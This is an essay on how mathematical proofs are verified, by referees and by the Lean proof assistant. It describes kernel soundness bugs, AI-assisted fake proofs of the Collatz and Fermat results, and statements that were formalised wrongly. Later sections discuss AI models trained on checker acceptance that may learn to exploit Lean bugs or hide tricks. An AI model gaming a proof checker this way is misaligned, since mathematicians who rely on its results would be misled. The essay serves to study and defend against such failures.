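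Most of the problems that Axiom found were typing errors, wrong entries in tables and forgotten assumptions. Another 34 were more significant. The worst was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that mathematicians use to show that the list has no gaps. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news article, explains that Walter takes groups from a certain family, looks at the parts that commute with particular elements of order two, and assumes that any simple group found there belongs to the same family. But starting from the group PSL₂(49) can lead to PSL₂(7), which is outside the family. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, writes that the theorem is true but the proof was flawed.

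Even the books that closed the gap in 2004 contained a false lemma. Aschbacher and Smith claimed that two quantities are always equal, but for the group SL₂(5) one of them is 1 where the equation requires 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality fixed the lemma, but a later step had used the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the argument to cover the affected cases.

Repairing Walter's proof took human knowledge as well as computing. Axiom consulted the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and a theory Solomon proposed in 1976 supplied the key idea for another route. The agents completed that route by proving a new theorem. After the formal proof was finished, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route that didn't need the new theorem.

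Group theorists had relied on the classification for decades and, if the formal proof holds up, they were right to. At the end of October, only the team itself had reviewed whether the proof's definitions match the original mathematics. Group theorists' confidence had come from a large body of results that agreed with one another and from a sense of which mistakes could be repaired, not from somebody having checked every step. Confidence of this kind has failed elsewhere. The Italian school of algebraic geometry published celebrated theorems between the 1880s and the 1930s, and Fukui recounts that some were false and that Oscar Zariski and André Weil later had to rebuild the subject on new foundations.

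### A dispute with no arbiter

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four long papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture is about positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d = 30, and c is much larger than d. The conjecture is that such cases are rare, in the sense that for any ε > 0, only finitely many triples have c greater than d^(1+ε).

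Mochizuki's proof relied on a large theory he had developed himself, which other number theorists found very hard to follow. Three months after the proof appeared, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that a proof counts only if its author can readily convince other mathematicians. On this view, the author is responsible for persuading readers, and those who cannot follow have no duty to keep trying.

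In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap in Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, at Corollary 3.12, which they believed no small change could repair. Mochizuki said they had misread the argument. In 2021 the journal of Mochizuki's own institute published the papers. He is its chief editor, but a special committee made the decision without him. Most number theorists still do not accept the proof.

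In this case, a journal's referees and editors approved the argument, but two leading experts identified a specific step that they say fails. Neither side recognises an authority that could overrule it, so the dispute has no final arbiter.

A machine check could settle the dispute in Mochizuki's favour. If his supporters wrote the argument as a formal proof, including the disputed corollary, and a kernel accepted it, that would refute the objection. Failure to produce such a proof would be less conclusive, because supporters could blame the translation, but the attempt would force them to write down what the corollary assumes. Fukui found the hole in the magic-square paper this way. Nobody had formalised Mochizuki's argument by November 2026, according to Fukui.

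In December 2020, Scholze challenged Lean users to verify one of his own theorems because he was not sure that his proof was right. The theorem is a central result in condensed mathematics, a new framework for combining algebra with topology. The resulting project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, finished in July 2022 and confirmed the theorem. Scholze had won a Fields Medal in 2018, which made him the sort of trusted author whose technical arguments, Voevodsky had complained, hardly anyone checks. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* uses the phrase "trust bottleneck" for mathematicians' dependence on results they cannot all verify themselves.

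The experiment still needed human readers. AI could not yet do the translation, so people had to understand each step well enough to write it in Lean, and the kernel then caught whatever they had misunderstood. AI agents did most of the writing for the 2026 proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the classification, so writing a step in Lean no longer required a person to understand it.

### What decided these cases

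Fukui concludes that formalisation, rather than more refereeing, resolved the hardest cases of the past fifty years. This is true of the Kepler conjecture and the Liquid Tensor Experiment, but experts had settled Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone could have formalised the proofs.

Journal decisions settled very little in any of these cases. The field accepted Perelman's proof without peer review but was not convinced by Hsiang's and Mochizuki's, which had passed it. Mathematicians used the classification of finite simple groups as a theorem for two decades while part of its proof was still missing. When they speak of human verification as the last word on a famous problem, they must mean the slower judgement of everyone competent to judge the proof, rather than a referee's report.

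That judgement was most reliable when many experts wanted to know the answer, someone could explain the difficult steps, and one person could follow the whole argument. Wiles's proof met all of these conditions. Perelman left the detailed exposition to others, but enough of them took it on. Mochizuki's proof received plenty of attention, and he replied to objections, but his replies did not persuade the critics. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture had willing referees and available authors, but its calculations were too long. More referees would not have helped much, since each would have faced the same three gigabytes. The Riemann hypothesis proof was in a worse position than Hales's on both length and explanation, since it ran to 17 million lines and its author had not mastered the surrounding mathematics.

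These cases are weak evidence about how the two kinds of checking compare. They are famous because something remarkable happened, so they overstate both how much care a proof normally receives and how often refereeing breaks down. The formal proofs are also a biased sample. Nobody would have spent 20 years of labour formalising a proof they expected to fail, so unsurprisingly the theorems they chose turned out to be true. In several cases, the machine also checked a different argument from the one people had read.

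A fair comparison would give the same proofs, some with known errors, to referees and to people or AI systems that formalise them, then count the errors each group missed and the correct proofs each wrongly rejected. None of these cases comes close to such a test, and neither do the *Annals* theorems that Browning and colleagues put into Lean.

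## How a proof assistant checks a proof and where the checker can fail

Flyspeck ended the doubt about the Kepler conjecture only for people who trust the software behind it. A modern proof assistant contains far more code than anyone could vouch for, so its designers try to make the correctness of its proofs depend only on the small kernel. A very simple theorem shows how Lean does this.

### What the kernel receives

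The theorem is that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true.

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement. Given two propositions p and q, and a proof h that both are true, the author must prove q ∧ p ("q and p"). The lines after `by` are tactics, which are instructions for building the proof. The first splits the goal into two smaller ones, q and p, and the other two prove these using the right and left halves of h.

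Lean carries out the tactics and produces a finished object called a proof term. It passes this term to the kernel together with the statement. Slightly simplified, the term is:

```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) => And.intro h.right h.left
```

This is a function that takes a proof of p ∧ q and returns a proof of q ∧ p. In Lean, every statement is a type, meaning a description that objects can fit, and a proof of the statement is an object that fits it. The kernel works out the term's type from its parts and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement. One of its main rules is that if f turns proofs of A into proofs of B, and a is a proof of A, then f applied to a is a proof of B. Here `And.intro` combines proofs of two propositions into a proof that both hold. Since `h.right` proves q and `h.left` proves p, the whole term proves q ∧ p, and the kernel accepts it. If the author had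 put the two halves in the other order, the term would have proved p ∧ q instead, and the kernel would have rejected it.

The kernel can also calculate. A proof of 2 + 2 = 4 can consist of the single word `rfl`, which proves only that a thing equals itself. The kernel evaluates 2 + 2, gets 4, and finds the same number on both sides. It rejects `rfl` as a proof of 2 + 2 = 5.

Tactics can be long, complicated programs and may contain mistakes. But according to Lean's manual, a faulty tactic does not threaten the system's soundness, because the kernel still has to accept the term it produces. The kernel checks an AI model's proof in the same way, regardless of who found it or how, so mathematicians can accept a proof from a source they have no reason to trust.

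### Placeholders and axioms

An author can type `sorry` in place of a missing part of a Lean proof. Lean gives a warning but continues, filling the gap with `sorryAx`, an axiom that proves anything. When the kernel accepts a theorem, the editor shows two blue check marks beside it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, these marks appear even if the theorem depends on an earlier lemma that contains `sorry`.

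To detect such gaps, a reader can type `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name. Lean then lists every axiom that the theorem, or anything it relies on, has used. The list for `swap` is empty. Most serious mathematics in Lean uses some or all of three standard axioms:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.
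- `Classical.choice` picks an object from any collection known not to be empty, even when there is no rule for picking one. Lean's library uses it to derive the principle that every proposition is either true or false.

Any other name on the list needs an explanation. It may be `sorryAx`, or an assumption the author added, or a sign that the proof relies on "native evaluation", in which the kernel accepts a compiled program's answer instead of doing the calculation itself. In advice for people who bring claimed proofs to the Lean community, Jason Rute (2025) said that an axiom could stand in for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but warned that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

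The list of axioms a theorem depends on can change even if its proof does not. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line theorem about remainders that uses two of the standard axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and all three under 4.36.0, because the newer release finds a different library proof of a routine fact. The change is harmless, but anyone who reports a list of axioms should also report the version of Lean.

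### How a gap becomes a hypothesis

A missing step in a proof can stop its author from completing a formalisation, as happened with Fukui's failed proof about magic squares. The proof was an induction on k, the number of different primes that divide the entries and leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Lean accepted the cases up to k = 2, but Fukui could not complete the step to larger values. In the manuscript, that step relied on the mistaken argument about polynomials.

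In prose, an author can pass over such a step without noticing. In Lean there were only a few options: prove the missing claim, type `sorry`, add the claim as an axiom, or write it into the theorem as a hypothesis. Fukui had decided to count only results that depend on the three standard axioms, which ruled out `sorry` and a new axiom. In outline, with invented names, the final theorem therefore had the form:

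```
theorem no_square_of_squares (h : MissingClaim) : NoSuchMagicSquare
```

Like `swap`, this is a function that turns one proof into another. It takes a proof h of the missing claim and returns a proof that no such magic square exists. The kernel correctly accepted it as a theorem, but nobody can use it to settle the problem without first supplying h.

Lean found the error without processing the sixty-page manuscript that a referee would have read, so Fukui still had to work out where the manuscript skipped the claim. The formal version also leaves open whether the claim is false or merely unproved, but later mathematicians can now work on that single, precise question instead of searching the paper for a flaw.

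Fukui wanted to know where the proof failed, but an author who wanted to hide the failure could have put the missing claim in one of many definitions, where a reader might not notice it. The Lean Language Reference separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category as a precaution. Whether or not an AI intends to mislead, a system that keeps trying until the kernel accepts something may find a trick as easily as a proof.

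### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard published a four-test procedure for checking proofs that come with Lean code on 12 November, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He was responding to OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without code because of a sign error. Buzzard has no reason to think that the Lean code for the papers that have it would fail the tests, but for many of them nobody has carried out all four.

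1. **Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?** A person has to read both. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code for about 38 does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture in commutative algebra, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

2. **Does the code compile?** Someone other than the author should run it, in a sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the computer, because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles and could delete files. The tester also needs the right version of Lean. When Artificial Wasteland put these questions to 26 of its own files, two no longer compiled under the latest release.

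3. **Does the code prove the theorem as stated?** The tester lists the axioms and compares the theorem with a clean copy of the statement. The comparison is necessary because Lean lets authors redefine notation, so a familiar-looking line in a large project can have an unfamiliar meaning.

4. **Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?** The tester exports the finished proof and runs it through other checkers, preferably ones that different people have written in different programming languages.

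A tool called Comparator automates much of the checking needed to answer the third question and some of that needed for the fourth. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, someone the tester trusts writes a "challenge" file containing the statement, usually with `sorry` in place of the proof, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data that cannot run code. It then checks that the submission proves the same statement from the permitted axioms, and replays the proof through one or more kernels.

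One test is not enough to check a proof, as Sonny shows in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* with seven tiny Lean files that all compile. One is a genuine proof that 2 + 2 = 4, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms exposes two of the six fakes, and replaying the proof through a kernel exposes another. The remaining three pass every automatic check, including one by a separately written kernel. Their proofs are valid, but altered definitions change what the theorems mean, which only a person who reads the statement and its definitions will notice.

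### What checking costs

Answering the last three questions mostly takes computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own machine soon ran out of memory. Buzzard told the company that no judgement was possible until the code compiled. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. Because Anthropic supplied the hardware for a test of its own proof, the test was less independent than an outside test should be, though anyone with a large enough machine can repeat it.

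Formal proofs are long partly because they leave nothing out. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), describes the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof has 73,000 lines of Lean and a 70-page paper, so its factor is about 23 if a page holds 45 lines. AI also tends to write more code than necessary. Hales describes a formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that had about 500,000 lines until its authors cut it to about 200,000.

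Compiling a proof is usually slower than checking the finished proof term, because the computer has to run every tactic, including searches that lead nowhere. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one recent checker gets through all of it in about 100 seconds. Larger projects are still difficult to check. The exported Riemann proof takes up 62 gigabytes, and Sutherland advises anyone repeating the full comparison to have about 100 gigabytes of memory. De Moura, who created Lean, mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the current way of using outside checkers does not scale that far. If projects grow faster than checkers improve, fewer people will be able to verify a result for themselves.

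### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Nobody had established that the conjecture is false, yet the "disproof" contained no `sorry` and passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker.

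The proof exploited a soundness bug, a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False`, a proposition that is false by definition. Anything follows from a falsehood, so a kernel that accepts such a proof can be made to accept any statement and its negation. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug.

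Ordinary Lean code could not trigger this fault, because another part of Lean rejects the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel. Someone had to write a program that sent the definition to the kernel directly. Some people suggested restricting such programs, but de Moura rejected the idea. An attacker could still alter Lean's stored files or its memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions without help from the rest of the system.

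Comparator would not have caught the trick either. People could exploit the Lean bug even when using comparator, according to the release note for the fix, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026). Nanoda did not have the same bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar's proof exploited both. Nanoda's author had fixed its bug a week before the report about Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of the nanoda bug.

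The episode matters because a kernel's approval is much weaker evidence if someone can trigger a fault on purpose. In the invented example of 2,000 claimed solutions, 100 of them right, a proof that one referee approved had only a 20% chance of being right. A kernel that accepts every right proof and one in 10,000 wrong ones would accept the 100 right proofs and, on average, 0.19 wrong ones, so an accepted proof would have a 99.8% chance of being right. That figure holds only if wrong proofs trigger the fault by accident, because someone who knows how to trigger it can get a wrong proof accepted every time.

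### More bugs, and more people looking

AI models have made such faults easier to find. A week before the Collatz bug came to light, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug was less serious because, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) explains, an attacker needed to run a program inside the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible, and Comparator was immune. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in the kernel, all of which the developers fixed.

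Other faults lie outside the kernel. *log who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) describes a night-long test in which Claude fed more than 105 million inputs to a compression library written in Lean and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed a bogus proof of that theorem, a few lines long, with blue check marks beside it. Ilunga's team at the security firm Trail of Bits had used GPT-5.6 to find a text-handling function whose compiled version did not match its logical definition. The kernel itself was sound, but a mismatch of this kind is dangerous when a proof relies on native evaluation. Such a proof has an extra axiom on its list, so asking Buzzard's third question would expose it.

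Many of the bugs being discovered in Lean had been present for some time, and people found them because they had better tools and were looking harder. The rising count therefore does not mean that Lean is becoming less reliable. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that very few soundness bugs had turned up over many years before the "short spike" of 2026. That earlier record is less reassuring than it once seemed, because it may reflect how little anyone had searched.

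### Do independent checkers help?

*Lean4Lean*, Mario Carneiro's 2024 paper about a Lean checker, lists three protections against kernel bugs: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. Testing is the weakest against soundness bugs, which are rare and usually arise in cases the programmer didn't think of and so didn't test. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site, tries to test more broadly by running checkers on collections of valid and invalid proofs. It ranks the checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. By December it had 36 checkers.

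Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, is sceptical of reimplementation. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, nanoda failed too. He also thinks that putting too much into Lean's kernel made the bug more likely. In the older design that Isabelle follows, a program can create theorems only by calling a small set of trusted rules, and it can discard each step after carrying it out. Lean instead keeps the whole proof as an object, which takes a lot of memory and needs a more complicated kernel to check it. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs as well.

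Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every one of the further kernel bugs Selsam found. This answers part of Paulson's objection, since it shows that a second checker can catch real faults in the first. But people had deliberately looked for those faults, and there is still no known case of a second checker stopping a false theorem that mathematicians were about to believe. Stored proofs have another advantage that Paulson's argument leaves out. Sceptics can examine them with their own software instead of rerunning the program whose reliability is in question.

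A second checker adds more when it is more independent of the first, just as a second referee adds less if both referees share blind spots. Nanoda's author wrote it independently, and fooling both checkers took two different bugs. Carneiro's lean4lean, however, had copied its treatment of the relevant definitions from the official kernel, including the bug. Knowing how many checkers accepted a proof is therefore less informative than knowing how they were written.

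### Checkers with their own proofs

The third protection is to prove that a checker works. Breitner first tried a checker that would justify each step within set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. This would have shown that each proof it accepted was sound, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use. Its successor, con-leche, comes with one general proof that anything it accepts is sound, so it can check individual proofs at full speed.

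Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, the collection has a model in set theory, meaning a system of sets in which they are all true. Since no model can make `False` true, con-leche can never accept a proof of it. De Moura says the correctness proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, the kind of fault behind the Collatz "disproof". It also addresses the suspicion that Lean's rules might be inconsistent, provided the set theory is consistent.

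The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still contain a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs rely on different compilers and runtimes, so a single compiler fault is unlikely to affect both. Both were ready just in time for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities named them among the checkers that had accepted it.

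Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, so the check is somewhat circular. If that kernel had an undiscovered bug, the correctness proof could in principle have relied on it. This would be unlikely in a proof that Breitner supervised closely, and much less likely than a bug in an ordinary program. A separate effort to verify lean4lean may soon provide a second verified checker with a different development history.

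### What people still have to assume

Checking a proof always requires accepting some starting assumptions. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, which is why con-leche's guarantee depends on set theory. Hales offers some reassurance about Lean's logic. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into a type theory of the kind Lean uses, and a version of that type theory back into set theory. The second translation needs extra axioms asserting that certain extremely large infinite sets exist. Most specialists expect those axioms to be consistent, but nobody can prove it without assuming something at least as strong. A referee's approval of a prose proof depends on similar assumptions, usually unstated.

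A faulty memory chip could also turn a rejection into an acceptance, though the same error is very unlikely to occur on different machines. Comparator's sandbox must keep the submitted code from interfering with the check, and Comparator itself must handle the exported proof correctly. Repeating the check on different computers with different software can reduce these risks.

Repeated checking does not help if the specification is wrong. Con-leche's correctness proof is a formal proof of a formal statement, and someone has to confirm that this statement describes what a reliable checker should do. If the statement had left out a necessary condition, the kernel would still have accepted its proof. But people can review this one statement about the checker instead of millions of lines of its output.

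### A bet on whether experts would notice

After the Collatz episode, two specialists in formal methods made a public bet about whether a bad AI proof could fool experts for long. One of them reviews code for Mathlib. The pessimist wins if, within a year of the announcement, all of the following happen:

- Someone posts or publishes an AI-generated Lean proof, and people discuss it on the Lean community's forum, for example because it claims an important result.
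- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time examining and discussing it.
- The proof passes Comparator.
- It takes at least 48 hours to discover that the proof is flawed, because its statement is subtly wrong or because it exploits a subtle fault in Lean.

The loser of the bet will pay $256 to a charity of the winner's choice. The bet runs into the second half of 2027. Neither of the bogus proofs from 2026 counts, because Kumar published the Collatz "disproof" before the bet and Ilunga announced the Fermat proof as a fake. The Riemann hypothesis proof is the sort of case the bet describes, and a serious flaw in it would favour the pessimist, but nobody has reported such a flaw.

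The two agree that Lean still has undiscovered bugs and that some AI system will eventually exploit one. The pessimist expects this because AI companies train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and models trained this way often learn to cheat. A trick hidden in 100 million lines of code could be very hard to find. There is little direct evidence of such cheating so far. Breitner wrote on 3 December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

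The optimist relies on experts to find any exploit of the kernel, which has to appear somewhere in the exported proof. That proof is inert data that they can examine with many different tools. Such an examination would soon have exposed Kumar's trick, because rewriting its faulty definition as ordinary Lean code produces an error before the kernel is involved. The optimist concedes that this defence offers little protection against the other way to lose, in which the proof is valid but the trusted statement is wrong.

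## Whether the formal statement matches the open problem

A proof can be valid and still prove the wrong statement. Improving a proof assistant's kernel would not prevent this, because the open problem is not part of the kernel's input. Mathematicians posed the problem in prose, for readers who already knew the terms, so someone who understands both the problem and the formal statement has to compare them. An AI model can also make the comparison, but its judgment is as fallible as a referee's.

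### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard's post on Xena gives a two-line example, shown here in slightly different notation:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ¬ (a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n)
```

In words, if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0. Lean still compiles the statement, because a statement can be well formed without being true. The author can fix it by requiring a, b and c to be positive.

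This slip would do little harm. Nobody could prove the false version, and if an AI model announced a counterexample made of zeros, any reader would see the mistake. An unintended extra condition is more dangerous. Suppose the author added the positivity conditions but also, by mistake, required a = b. The theorem would then be that 2aⁿ = cⁿ has no positive solutions when n is at least 3. An undergraduate can prove that, and the kernel would accept the proof under the name `FermatsLastTheorem`.

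In general, a proof of the formal statement settles the problem if the formal statement implies the intended one, so the formal statement can be stronger than the problem but not weaker. For a disproof, the intended statement must imply the formal one instead.

### Statements that take thousands of lines

Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only whole-number arithmetic. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences, describes these conjectures as relatively safe to formalise because they also involve integers and elementary operations, so their meaning doesn't depend on a long chain of definitions.

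The Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay institute's prize problems, is much harder to state. It is, roughly, about which topological features of a space defined by polynomial equations come from smaller spaces also defined by polynomial equations. In November, Buzzard described a proposed Lean statement of the conjecture that relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Mathlib did not yet contain some necessary objects, such as the cycle class map, which connects the smaller spaces to the topology. To know what the final line of the statement means, a reader has to understand the definitions it depends on.

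The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is also hard to check. The file containing Axiom's statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom's code proves it.

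A proof that the list is complete is evidence that the definitions are correct. If the code had defined the Monster, the largest sporadic group, incorrectly, the real Monster would probably be missing from the list, which would make the claim of completeness false and impossible to prove. But the proof would still work if a definition were so loose that it let in groups that don't belong, because every finite simple group would still be on the list. To rule this out, someone has to read the definitions or prove separately that each entry belongs.

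Some mismatches can be found without expertise in definitions. For example, of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were complete. A reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily believe that a machine has checked its main result.

### A definition that everything satisfied

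*A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (Miller, 2026) reports an error that was much harder to see. The Vlasov equation describes how a large cloud of particles moves when each particle responds to the average force of all the others. Miller, a mathematician, directed an AI coding agent that formalised a derivation of this equation from Newton's laws.

A cloud of separate particles is too irregular to substitute directly into the equation, so mathematicians work with "weak" solutions. A weak solution must satisfy the equation on average when weighted by every test function, meaning every smooth function that equals zero outside some bounded region.

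Miller's first definition described smoothness with the symbol ⊤, which meant "analytic" in the project's version of Mathlib. That is a stricter condition than having derivatives of every order. An analytic function that is zero outside a bounded region must be zero everywhere, so the only test function left was the zero function. For that function the check reduces to 0 = 0, so any moving cloud counted as a solution, whatever forces acted on it.

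The code compiled throughout, and a list of axioms would not have revealed the error, because the proofs were valid. Miller found it by reading the definition and running a query that took thirty seconds. The symbol had a different meaning in earlier versions of Mathlib, and the old way of writing the condition still compiled. Fixing the error required changes in twelve places in the code.

The error was hard to notice partly because the early theorems concluded that something was a weak solution, which the faulty definition made trivial. A later theorem starts from a weak solution and shows that it follows the paths of individual particles. That theorem would have been false under the faulty definition, and the failure to prove it would probably have exposed the mistake. A definition is therefore better tested if some theorems use it as an assumption and others as a conclusion. This is a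 single project, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

### How experts vetted the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, but it depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that put the theory of this function into Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the hypothesis.

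The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, with two exceptions. The first is the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians have always set aside. The second is s = 1.

The zeta function has a pole at s = 1, meaning its values grow without bound as s approaches 1, so in ordinary mathematics it has no value there. A Lean function must return something for every input, so Mathlib's zeta function has a value at 1 that nobody chose and that resulted from how the function was constructed. Fukui recounts that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis depended on this value. If it had been 0, then s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1. The Lean statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers, and an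 AI model could have "disproved" it in a few lines.

Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, so the early version was correct, though only by luck. Adding the condition s ≠ 1 left the statement logically equivalent, but readers can now see that it is right without knowing the value.

The first reason the Lean and Mathlib communities gave for certifying Alpöge's proof was that experts had vetted this statement. Alpöge's release also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta, but it uses its own statements for that. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. In two of the three, a strict inequality excludes zeros whose real part is 0. With "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", those zeros would have made the statements false. This check is useful, but it came after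 the proof, and these statements had not had the years of scrutiny that the Mathlib statement had.

### What the safeguards catch and miss

Comparator, which checks a submitted theorem against a trusted challenge file, cannot detect a mistake in that file. One of Sonny's fake proofs of 2 + 2 = 5 uses a number system with only one number, where the equation is true. If someone put that statement into the challenge file, Comparator would accept the proof. Comparator also relies on the definitions behind the statement. According to a warning on Reservoir, users should download a pre-built copy of Mathlib only if they trust that nobody has altered its definitions.

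Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, called for challenge files for many open problems so that everyone would have the same target, but warned that a target could itself be wrong. In the same discussion, Boris Alexeev, who has solved several open problems with AI, said that when nobody is trying to cheat, the biggest problem is "misformalization", where a formal statement doesn't faithfully express the intended one.

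*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the largest effort to provide such targets, Google DeepMind's public collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. Its great advantage is that people other than the solver write the statements, before anyone has a proof to defend. When Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomial maps, mathematicians could confirm it against a statement already in the collection. OpenAI's Lean statement of the Navier–Stokes result is also the collection's, with changes only to notation and similar details.

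Writing a statement early doesn't make it correct, though. The maintainers have fixed 291 misformalizations. In about 87% of these, the original problem was clear and the person or AI translating it made a mistake. For example, one definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives every polynomial an infinite list of coefficients, which are 0 beyond its degree. Since 0 is even, no polynomial could satisfy the definition until someone restricted it to the coefficients up to the degree.

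An audit of 100 statements from an early release found at least 14 that were unfaithful. The audited statements came from the part of the collection that covers proved results and supporting facts, so the rate for open conjectures may differ. Four of the 14 were impossible to prove as written, three were weaker than they should have been, and seven had shifted in meaning but were still at least as difficult. *Formal Conjectures* treats only the three weaker ones as a risk of false success, which is reasonable for a benchmark that measures how well AI systems prove things. The shifted statements also matter when deciding whether an open problem is solved, because proving a different problem leaves the original open, even if the two are equally difficult.

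The collection's contributors also write test lemmas, which are small theorems that should hold if a definition is right. Test lemmas and other basic facts about definitions make up 36% of the collection. The lemma that x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition of polynomials, and the lemma that some test function is not zero would have exposed Miller's. But someone has to think of the right test, and a person who has misunderstood a definition is likely to make the same mistake in the tests.

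DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof can help find mistakes in formal statements that nobody anticipated. It regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements, and when people inspect its successes, they mostly find misformalizations. This works well for mistakes that make a problem easy. A mistake that leaves the problem hard can go unnoticed, because AlphaProof would fail on either version.

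AI is also doing more of the writing. Most recent contributors to the collection use AI tools, and reviewers use language models to compare the Lean code with the source. A person who knows the mathematics still has to review every contribution. But if that review became a formality, similar models might write, check and prove the same statement, and they could all misread the source in the same way.

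Mathematicians can sometimes avoid a complicated definition altogether by deriving a simpler statement. Guy Robin and Jeffrey Lagarias each showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers. Lagarias's version is that, for every positive whole number n,

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) log(Hₙ),

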